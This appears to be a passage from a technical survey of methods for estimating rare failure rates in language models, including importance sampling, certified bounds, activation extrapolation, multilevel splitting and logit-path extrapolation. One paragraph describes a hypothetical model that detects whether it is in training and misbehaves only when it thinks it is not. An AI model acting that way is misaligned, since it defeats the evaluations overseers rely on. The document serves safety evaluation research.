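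The proposal starts with every value of every blank equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the method samples some problems, finds the ones the model gets wrong, and shifts probability toward the values in those problems, using weights to correct for earlier shifts. The final proposal mixes in 10 to 50 percent of the original distribution so that no weight becomes too large. The table shows the savings for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a majority vote over 16 answers and a 10 percent mix. Concentration describes the most uneven blank in each template and ranges from 0, if failures are spread evenly over its values, to nearly 1, if a few values account for all of them.

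| Template | Concentration of failures | Reduction in trials |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | none |
| 0 | 0.87 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 0.91 | 11-fold |
| 6 | 0.98 | 156-fold |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional, as most of the others, across three models, are between 1-fold and 17-fold. Voting increases the savings because the failures that remain after it are concentrated in problems that the model repeatedly gets wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math on one template, the saving rose from 3.7-fold with 4 votes to 16-fold with 16. A product that generates only one answer per problem would benefit less.

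"Five nines" in the paper's title means 99.999 percent reliability, or a failure rate of 0.001 percent. The rates that Kim and colleagues estimate by reweighting run from about 0.025 to 2.6 percent, so even the lowest is about 25 times that limit. Where a model never failed, they give an ordinary binomial bound of 5.3 in a million, which meets the five-nines standard. But to save computation, they drew the million trials for this bound from a stored pool of answers, so it applies to that pool and not directly to new answers from the model.

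The confidence intervals assume that the errors follow a bell curve. The researchers checked this by repeating each test 100 times, and report only the settings whose intervals contained the known rate 98 to 100 times. A developer who doesn't know the rate can't make this check, and a proposal that misses a kind of failure would produce narrow but wrong intervals. The method also needs the probability of every possible question, which is available for questions generated from a template but not for real traffic.

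### From an estimate to an upper bound

A certificate has to hold even if the proposal is poor. The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply, because weighted outcomes are no longer just 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, solve this for robots and vehicles in two steps. First, they limit the weights by drawing only a fraction α of the trials from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the real one. The combined g(x) is then at least (1 − α) · f(x), so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Second, they use a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. With confidence 1 − δ,

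p ≤ p̂ + √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the measured variance of the weighted outcomes. If the proposal misses some failures, V can be misleadingly small, but the last term doesn't depend on the data. It allows for unseen failures with weights as large as W. Without a limit on the weights, this term would be infinite and there would be no certificate.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, the assurance company that helped develop the method, describes it as finding the dangerous region, targeting it and then certifying the result. In one test, a simulated quadrotor drone had to stay within a range of heights. The learned region didn't contain every failure, so the researchers took only 15 percent of the trials from it. After a million trials, Dietrich and colleagues obtained a weighted upper bound of 0.0138, compared with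 0.0143 from direct sampling. The true rate was about 0.0137, so the weighted bound was less than 1 percent too high and the direct one about 4 percent too high.

That failure rate is almost 14,000 times the developer's tolerance, and the advantage mostly disappears at one in a million. With the same 15 percent mix, 95 percent confidence and no failures, the last term alone requires 10.1 million trials to bring the bound down to T, compared with 3.0 million under the rule of three. A sharper inequality would have limited benefit, because if the targeted distribution misses a kind of failure, only the other 85 percent of trials can reveal it. A 95 percent chance of seeing such a failure at rate T then requires at least 3.5 million trials.

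The method does better when the system has some failures and the proposal samples those failures more often. Suppose the true rate is T/2 and the targeted distribution makes every failure 1,000 times more common. The developer then needs about 23 million trials for a 95 percent chance of an upper bound below T, compared with 31.4 million for direct sampling. A much larger reduction in trials is possible only if the developer assumes that the proposal covers every important kind of failure, and more trials from the same proposal can't justify that assumption.

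The bound could be adapted to language models, but the mixing has to apply to whole answers. One of the settings used by Angell and colleagues allows blending the two models half and half at each token. This limits the ratio for each token to 2, so the weight of a 100-token answer could be as large as 2¹⁰⁰. Choosing one model at random before each answer, with equal chances, limits the weight of the entire answer to 2. If the developer also draws a new prompt from real traffic for each trial, the bound covers the population rate p rather than the rate on a single prompt. Altering the model still wouldn't help with failures that come from a few very rare prompts, because it wouldn't make those prompts appear more often.

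DNV stresses that the guarantee holds only if the simulator represents the real system well enough and the distribution of operating conditions is appropriate.

### Lower bounds without sampling error

Nazeri and colleagues object that earlier estimates of the probability of harmful answers, including those of Angell and colleagues, come without a guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a guaranteed lower bound by using a tree search to find harmful answers and adding up their probabilities. They treat an answer as harmful once a harmful passage appears, whatever follows, so the search can stop there and count the probability of every continuation at once. More computation can only raise the bound. The bound has no error probability δ because it doesn't depend on a random sample of answers, but it still relies on the judge's labels.

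In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B about the best ways to rob a bank. At a temperature of 0.4, a search that generated only 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of 1.34 in a million on the probability of a harmful answer. This would refute a developer's claim that the probability for this prompt was below one in a million. At a rate equal to the bound, direct sampling would need about 750,000 answers on average to find one failure. Refuting a claim about the whole population is harder, because each prompt's bound must be multiplied by its share of traffic. If one request in 10,000 were this question, it would add only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the lower bound on p.

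A low result can't establish safety, because the search may have missed the harmful answers. For a request to Phi-4 at the same temperature, the lower bound was 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴, while the Clopper-Pearson upper bound from the same number of tokens was 0.26. In principle, adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers would also give an exact upper bound, since harmful answers could have at most the remaining probability. But showing that the rate is below one in a million would require finding harmless answers that account for more than 99.9999 percent of the total probability. Even if every token in a 100-token answer has a 90 percent chance of being chosen, the whole answer has a probability of less than 0.003 percent, so the search would have to cover a very large number of answers.

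## Outputs rarer than the sampling budget in small language models

Importance sampling and tree search both depend on finding failures, so neither helps much with a failure that nobody can find. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study what they call low-probability estimation, the general problem of estimating the chance of an output too rare to appear in any practical number of direct samples. They chose models small enough to measure the true probabilities by brute force, so that they could check their estimates.

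The three models are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. Each always outputs its most probable next token. A "failure" here is the output of one chosen token, which need not be harmful. The prompts come from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, random English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals. For every model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) and picked up to 256 tokens that the model output at rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator then estimated those rates with about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, direct sampling has a 94 percent chance of never producing an output whose true rate is one in a million.

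### Searching for prompts or extrapolating from activations

Two of the four estimators search for prompts that trigger the target token and reweight those prompts, as in importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, the score that a model gives every token before choosing the highest. It then multiplies each token's original probability by e^(λs), where s is the estimated rise and λ controls how strongly the search favors tokens with a high s. It draws 256 prompts, updates its estimates of s, and repeats this 256 times.

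ITGIS can miss combinations of tokens. If a model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match, no single token makes the target more likely by itself. Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole prompts instead. It takes a random walk through the possible prompts, changing one token at a time, and accepts or rejects each change so that in the long run it visits each prompt x in proportion to f(x) · e^(λM(x)), where f(x) is the prompt's original probability and M(x) is the target's logit.

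The other two estimators work even if the target token never appears in a sample. They run ordinary random prompts, record the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an output) or its logits, and extrapolate from these to estimate the target token's probability. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. Their simple baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each prompt, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates the probability that the gap is zero or less.

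Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is more ambitious:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record each final activation, a list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates every token's logit.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
3. Find the point closest to the average activation at which the target token would win. Call the direction from the average to this point d.
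4. Split each activation into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including parts from different prompts, to make n² synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, as many as there were prompts in the brute-force test. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can sort the a's and count how many fall inside instead of checking each activation.

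The gain comes from assuming that a and b are independent. Suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusual, and each is unusual in one prompt in a thousand. If they are independent, the target's rate is one in a million, and a developer who samples 65,536 prompts would see each unusual value about 66 times but would probably never see both together. If they are always unusual together, the rate is one in a thousand, and if they never are, it is zero. Redundant flight software raised the same difficulty. The rescaling in step 2 removes correlation, but two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

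To be efficient, QLD also needs both parts to matter about equally. In that case, roughly p^(−1/2) prompts are enough for a non-zero estimate, or about 1,000 when p is one in a million. If b counts twice as much as a, QLD needs about p^(−5/9) prompts, or 2,200. If the outcome depends on a alone, mixing in other b's adds nothing, so QLD needs a million prompts, just like direct sampling.

The table gives average scores over the eight distributions. Lower is better, and a perfect estimator would score zero. The "best constant" stands in for direct sampling, which nearly always estimates the probability as zero at these rates.

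| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods on average. MHIS does best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But even its score of 1.48 is poor for a certificate. An estimator always too low by a factor of 3.8, or always too high by a factor of 11, would get the same score, and the developer's relative margin of 50 percent is far stricter than that.

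### Estimating a failure without an example

Wu and Hilton remain more interested in extrapolation, although importance sampling performed better. One reason is that importance sampling has to search for inputs that produce the rare output, and sometimes there is no known way to find them. SHA-256, for example, is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. A better estimate comes from treating all codes as equally likely, which requires no search.

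Wu and Hilton also want to use the estimates in training, where a developer could adjust a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this means finding prompts that cause failures and training on them, which is adversarial training. Training with an estimator that needs no such prompts might reduce failures that nobody has found. ARC, where they did this work, has in mind a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and misbehaves only when it concludes that it isn't. An evaluator might not know which clues to supply, but could define a distribution of prompts broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the rate of catastrophic outputs across it.

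QLD is a long way from this. Its accuracy stops improving as n grows and remains worse than that of the search methods, so the independence assumption is limiting it and more computing power won't help. The experiment is also much simpler than real use, because every token in a prompt is independent of the others and the failure is a single token that a developer could just block.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, avoid sampling altogether. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and sometimes finer details of their distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method beat direct sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its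 advantage grew as the probability being estimated fell. However, these networks had random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution, and the calculations don't yet handle the structure that training gives a language model.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting is an older technique that makes the search itself easier. It needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to failing. The tester sets a series of levels L₁, L₂, …, L_k, with failure at the last, and uses the fact that a system must pass each level to reach the next:

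p = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach L_k, given L_(k−1)).

Suppose there are six levels, and one trial in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on. The failure rate is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, but the tester only has to measure probabilities of one in ten. The tester starts with 1,000 random trials, of which about 100 reach the first level. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again and changes each copy at random, rejecting any change that would take it below the first level. About 100 of the new trials reach the second level, and the tester repeats the process for the remaining levels.

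If the copies at each level behave like fresh independent samples, each measured probability has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Over six levels this adds up to 0.054, which gives a relative standard error of 23 percent from 6,000 trials. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million trials for the same error. In practice the reduction is smaller, because each copy usually needs many random changes before it differs enough from its parent. And if the score doesn't indicate how close a copy is to failing, as when one exact password triggers the failure, the intermediate levels don't help the search.

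In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the technique to prompts, so they can test commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the models' activations. Text is hard to change by small amounts, so they make random changes to a list of numbers and convert the list into a prompt using a separate open model's vocabulary. They score the commercial models by answer length, because very long answers waste computing power. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts are strings of tokens that few users would send, and the estimated rates change with the model that supplies the vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in deployment.

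*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies the random changes to activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero. The method, GA-AMLS, keeps a population of 2,000 activations and attempts 900 moves with each at every level. To keep the activations realistic, it fits a probability distribution to activations from 65,536 ordinary prompts and favors moves toward values that are likely under that distribution.

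The result is the target's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under real prompts. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, fitting a bell curve made 92 percent of the estimates at least a thousand times too low. The share fell to 8 percent with the distribution Parulekar and Liu normally use, which makes extreme values more likely. An extreme activation might also be one that no prompt can produce. Parulekar and Liu offer the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a certificate.

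Repeating GA-AMLS wouldn't expose these errors. Across five runs per token, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2 percent of the variation in error size, and differences between tokens accounted for the rest. A developer could therefore run GA-AMLS five times on the same token and get similar estimates that are all wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Sharing out samples while the model writes

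The weighted-ensemble method of Liu and colleagues applies a related idea to complete answers from larger models. The model generates many answers to one prompt in parallel, pausing at set points. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies or drops answers so that each group has about the same number. It adjusts the answers' weights to keep each group's total weight unchanged.

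Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look dangerous. After the pause, there are 500 dangerous-looking answers that share a weight of 0.01 and 500 harmless-looking ones that share 0.99. Each dangerous-looking answer that fails now adds 0.00002 to the estimate instead of 0.001, so the method can measure much smaller rates. It also keeps sampling the harmless-looking answers, in case some of them fail. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers, because the model never changes.

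Poorly chosen groups make the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of grouping on a small story-writing model that wrote about 12.4 toxic stories per million for one prompt. Random groups needed more than five times as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, and groups based only on the toxicity score of the unfinished story needed more than twice as many. The best approach grouped stories by the model's activations early on and by toxicity later, and needed about half as many samples as direct sampling.

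With one of these combined groupings, the estimates from 40 runs averaged within 1 percent of the reference rate. The agreement is partly luck, because single runs varied by 1.7 times the rate, so their average is uncertain by about 26 percent. The reference rate itself comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million.

Importance sampling gave inaccurate estimates for three kinds of request to the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Weighted-ensemble estimates from the same number of samples were closer, differing from the reference rates by an average of 14, 16 and 26 percent. The method had a clear advantage over direct sampling only for the rarest failure, which had a rate of 0.25 percent. This is 2,500 times the developer's tolerance of one in a million, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform for failures that rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026)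 instead combines samples from several versions of the answer distribution, each biased toward the rare event by a different amount.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny rate

To compare estimators, researchers need a rule for how bad a wrong estimate is, and the choice of rule can change which estimator wins. The most familiar rule is squared error, (p̂ − p)², which measures absolute error. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate:

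p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The score is zero when the estimate is exact and infinite when the estimate is zero. Since their estimators often return zero, Wu and Hilton first transform each estimate x into ax^c + b, where b turns the zeros into a small positive number. For each token they score, they choose the a, b and c that give the lowest score on the other tokens, using those tokens' known true rates. A developer couldn't do this, because the true rates are what the developer is trying to estimate.

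Parulekar and Liu avoid the transformation with a shifted-power loss:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (from p to p̂) (t − p) / (t + s)^α dt.

The integral adds up a penalty from the true rate to the estimate. Raising α makes the penalty steeper near zero, which increases the loss for underestimates. The factor in front keeps the loss for a tenfold error about the same at any true rate. The shift s, a tiny positive number, keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With no shift, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura-Saito loss, and α = 0 without the factor in front gives half the squared error. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high has the same loss as one ten times too low.

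The table below gives the scores of three estimates when the true rate is one in a million. The last two rows use Parulekar and Liu's shifts, 3.5 × 10⁻¹² and 3.3 × 10⁻¹³.

| Loss | Estimate of 0 | Estimate of 10⁻⁷ | Estimate of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Itakura-Saito | infinite | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 1,065 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
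| Shifted-power, α = 2 | 3.0 million | 6.7 | 1.4 |

Under squared error, an estimate of zero is almost as good as 10⁻⁷, and both are far better than 10⁻⁵. The Itakura-Saito loss is lowest for 10⁻⁵ among the three and infinite for zero. The most common events also dominate an average of squared errors, since a tenfold overestimate produces a squared error 100 million times larger at a true rate of 10⁻⁵ than at 10⁻⁹.

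The shift adds s to both the true rate and the estimate before comparing them. It acts as an absolute floor, because differences between rates far below s hardly affect the score. This resembles the mixed criterion, which ignores relative error below the crossover rate. If the developer uses α = 2 and sets s to 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the tolerance, an estimate of zero receives a penalty of 7.6 when the true rate is one in a million, but only 0.00005 when it is one in a billion.

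Parulekar and Liu set their floor far lower, so that it wouldn't blur comparisons at a true rate of 10⁻⁹. The low floor makes the penalty for an estimate of zero very large. At α = 2, the penalty is about p/s, which is 3,000 for a true rate of 10⁻⁹ and 30 million for 10⁻⁵. A single zero at the top of the range adds about 118,000 to the average over 256 tokens. An estimator's average can therefore depend mostly on a few zeros and be a poor measure of the accuracy of its other estimates.

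The losses also favor different estimates when the true rate is uncertain. Suppose a developer thinks a rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵. The expected Itakura-Saito loss is lowest when the developer reports the average, 5.05 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to 505 expected failures in 100 million requests. The expected shifted-power loss at α = 1.5 is lowest at 10⁻⁶, because its front factor gives more weight to the lower rate. That estimate is a factor of 10 from both possible rates, but it corresponds to only 100 expected failures.

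### Why the best method changes

Parulekar and Liu scored all the estimators except the Gaussian baseline on Wu and Hilton's test, without transforming the estimates. The table shows the averages.

| Estimator | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
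| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

The search methods, which beat QLD in the original paper, now come last because their zeros count in full. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the QLD code, which improved its results. GA-AMLS has the lowest scores at α = 1.5, though it barely beats QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD is clearly better on all three models.

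QLD tends to overestimate the true rate, while GA-AMLS is more often close to it but sometimes far below. Two hypothetical estimators show how this reverses the ranking. One always gives ten times the true rate, and the other is exactly right for 98 percent of tokens but gives a thousandth of the true rate for the remaining 2 percent.

| Loss | Always ten times too high | Usually exact, sometimes far too low |
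|---|---|---|
| Squared error, at p = 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Shifted-power, α = 2 | 1.4 | 19.8 |

At α = 2, the penalty grows almost in proportion to the size of an underestimate, but only logarithmically with the size of an overestimate. An estimate a thousand times too low incurs a penalty of 992, compared with 5.9 for one a thousand times too high. That underestimate carries the same penalty as about 700 tenfold overestimates combined.

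This asymmetry makes sense for deployment decisions. A developer whose estimates are always ten times too high will wrongly reject systems whose true rates are between T/10 and T. A developer whose estimate is a thousand times too low could approve a system with a true rate of one in 10,000, which would cause 10,000 serious failures in the period. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods in general, about 2 for overseeing a product's safety, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

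The best method also depends on how rare the failure is. GA-AMLS does best on the rarest tokens, where the reference rates are least certain. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference prompts should contain only about four occurrences, so the reference has a relative standard error of 48 percent. QLD scored better on the two- and four-layer models, even at α = 1.5, for tokens with true rates above about 0.5 in a million, a range that includes the developer's tolerance. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long to run.

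QLD tends to overestimate, but its estimates aren't upper bounds. At α = 2, even an estimate of 100 percent for a true rate of one in a billion would give a loss of only about 20, so overestimates alone can't explain QLD's average loss of 2,017 on the two-layer model. With hexadecimal prompts, its average loss on that model was about 14,600, so at least one estimate was more than 14,000 times too low.

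## Extrapolating from places where failures are common

Activation extrapolation predicts a rare output from a model's internal numbers. A developer can also extrapolate from failure rates measured in places where failures are common, such as on unusually risky prompts or in an earlier version of the model that fails often. If the failure rate changes in a regular way between those places and ordinary use, the developer can measure the trend where failures are common and extend it to where they are too rare to count.

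### A path between two models

Logit-path extrapolation uses the model under test and a less safe version of it, such as a copy from before safety training. The tester blends the two models' logits for the next token before choosing the token. Changing the blend gradually produces a path of intermediate models. The tester measures the failure rate at several points on the path where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against the position on the path, and extends a straight line to the model under test to estimate its failure rate.

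Suppose 10 percent of answers fail at one point, 1 percent fail one step closer to the safer model, and 0.1 percent fail one step closer still. Each step divides the rate by ten, so extending the line gives a predicted rate of one in a million for a model another three steps away. The tester never has to observe a failure that rare. But the line isn't guaranteed to stay straight. The log-odds between any two candidate tokens change linearly along the path, but a failure depends on many tokens and can happen in many ways, so its log rate can curve.

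*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) demonstrates the idea on a coding task. The model, Qwen3-8B, has to write an expression that checks whether two secret tokens match. Using an ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. The researchers fine-tuned the model to use a safe comparison function instead. But the original model already failed so rarely that a test of 2,000 answers from each version would typically contain no failures and couldn't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

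To make failures common, they reversed the change that fine-tuning had made and exaggerated it. If M is the original model and N the fine-tuned one, the amplified model gives the next token u the log-probability

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α · (log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)) − log Z_α,

where Z_α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and positive values go beyond the original in the less safe direction. A line through four points between α = 3.0 and α = 4.5 used 4,096 answers in total. It came within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly measured rates for both models, which had taken about 87 times as many answers. Reichherzer and colleagues put this partly down to luck, since the same line already fails a little further up the path.

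### A rate and a slope from one batch

Their own method, ALE, needs labeled answers at only one point on the path. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, and the percentage growth of a sum is the weighted average of the percentage growth of its parts. Suppose there are two failing answers, with probabilities of 3 and 1 percent, and a small increase in α makes the first 2 percent likelier and the second 6 percent likelier. The failure rate then rises by (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4, or 3 percent. In general,

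slope of log P(α) = average slope of log p_α(y) over failing answers y.

The tester computes the slope for a single answer, called its score, from token probabilities that both models have already produced. For each token in the answer, the tester takes the difference between the two models' log-probabilities and subtracts the average difference over all the tokens the amplified model could have chosen. The score is the sum of these results. The average score of the failures in a batch estimates the slope of the line, so the tester doesn't need to measure at a second point.

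If m of n answers fail at the measuring point α*, and their average score is ŝ, the estimated failure rate at another point β is

P̂(β) = (m/n) · e^((β − α*) · ŝ).

In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12.1 percent. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away. With a slope of 1.6, its estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.8), or about 1.8 in 100,000; with a slope of 1.4, it would be 5.5 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three.

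The measuring point must be far enough along the path that failures are common, but not so far that the rate is levelling off near 100 percent. Finding it by trial and error would use up the labels that ALE is meant to save. Reichherzer and colleagues instead measure how far the amplified model has moved from the original, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which needs token probabilities but no labels. The divergence rises with α and levels off once nearly every answer fails.

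If "failure" and "no failure" were the only two possible answers, this plateau would equal −ln q, where q is the original model's failure rate, so a rate of one in 10,000 would give a plateau of 9.2. In practice, amplification also changes which failing answers the model gives. This raises the plateau, so calculating q directly from it would give too low a rate. ALE therefore uses the plateau only to convert the divergence at each point into a rough failure rate. It then finds stretches of three intervals where the logarithm of this rough rate rises steadily, and measures at the far end of the last such stretch. In the secret-token example, a scan with 128 unlabeled answers per point led to α = 4.5, the end of the range that the researchers had picked by eye.

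Applying importance weights to the same failures gives a second estimate to check the first against. It doesn't assume a straight line, but it does require the amplified model to produce the kinds of failure that matter for the target. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both use the same failures. If amplification made credential leaks common but not database deletions, both estimates would mostly reflect leaks.

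### Where the line holds and where it bends

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 targets, each a model and prompt pair with at least five failures in a separate direct count. With 1,024 labeled answers per measuring point, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the median error was a factor of about 1.4. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. In a larger set of 49 targets, direct sampling with 1,024 labels found no failures for 30 of them. Spreading the labels over four points and fitting a line was less accurate than ALE, with a median error of a factor of 2.11 compared with 1.35 on the same 32 targets.

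ALE mainly reduces the number of answers that need labels. For 29 of the targets, which were short expressions like the secret-token check, it generated 50,200 answers and used labels for 14,300 of them. The researchers also tried reweighting from a point chosen with the labeled search that Angell and colleagues use. This was more accurate on these targets, with a median error of 1.19 compared with ALE's 1.36, but it needed labels for all 56,100 answers it generated. A computer program labeled the answers in these tests, so labeling took little effort. ALE's advantage would be larger if people had to read each answer.

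The other 12 targets were complete functions from CWEval, a benchmark for secure programming. The original model failed too often on these tasks, so the researchers used an earlier and a later checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run as the two ends of the path. The table shows six of the 12 results. The ratio of the estimate to the direct count is 1 when the two agree. The last column gives the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

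| Task and checkpoint | Direct rate | ALE estimate ÷ direct | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct | Failures also seen under amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Encryption, earlier | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| File loading, step 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| File loading, step 9 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Key length, later | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
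| Pattern matching, later | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

Reweighting is accurate when the amplified model produces the right failures, but it can be wrong by a factor of 10 to 80 when it doesn't. ALE's main estimate is steadier, though some of its successes look like luck. For example, both encryption estimates come from the same line, which is five times too high for the nearer checkpoint but only 31 percent too high for the farther one. The true curve must fall faster than the line at first and then more slowly, so the errors partly cancel.

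The result for file loading at step 9 is more worrying, because the estimate was about eight times too low. In every failure in the direct count, the program loaded the file safely but didn't catch an error that a malicious file could cause. Such a program fails the benchmark's test without showing the security flaw the test is meant to find. Few of these programs appeared under amplification, so the line followed the growth of other failures. At step 8, the estimate was almost exactly right even though none of these programs appeared.

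The line bends most predictably near saturation, because a failure rate can't exceed 100 percent and its logarithm flattens as the rate approaches that limit. A slope measured there is too shallow, so the extended line overestimates the rate at the other end. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the measuring point one unit further along the path, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. Moving it two units back kept 29 within that range, although four targets got no estimate. On one CWEval task, the scan chose a point where 698 of 1,024 answers failed, and the estimates would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the answers fail, but the researchers added this rule after seeing the direct counts for that task.

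A proved bound would need a limit on how much the line can bend. If its curvature never exceeds C over the distance Δ between the measuring point and the target, bending adds an error of at most CΔ²/2 to the logarithm of the estimate, on top of the sampling errors. Over the 5.5 units in the secret-token example, a curvature limit of 0.1 would allow the estimate to be off by a factor of 4.5. The batch shows the curvature only at the measuring point. Checking it along the rest of the path would mean sampling where failures are rare, which the method is meant to avoid.

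The tests also do not cover the developer's case. The lowest rates are still tens of times the one-in-a-million tolerance T. By comparison, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) checked a form of importance sampling on events as rare as one in a billion. All 41 ALE targets involve one base model and fixed prompts, and they concern the rate for a single prompt, q(x), rather than the population rate p.

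### From the riskiest test prompts to the riskiest in use

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts instead of models. They estimate q(x) for every test prompt, which gives more information than a single pass or fail. They then study how the largest q(x) grows with the number of prompts, and forecast its size in deployment.

They first convert each q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Next, they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit the line

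ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Setting this share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln q by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a q of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a q of 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so −ln q shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, q is about 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7 percent for 100,000 and 6.5 percent for a million.

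The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. They support this assumption by analogy with how language models improve during training, then test whether it works.

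Their main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast failures in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as large. (For the chance of at least one failure, they reused prompts to simulate deployments of up to 500,000.) They usually calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this takes only one pass through the model. The table converts their average log-scale errors into factors. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

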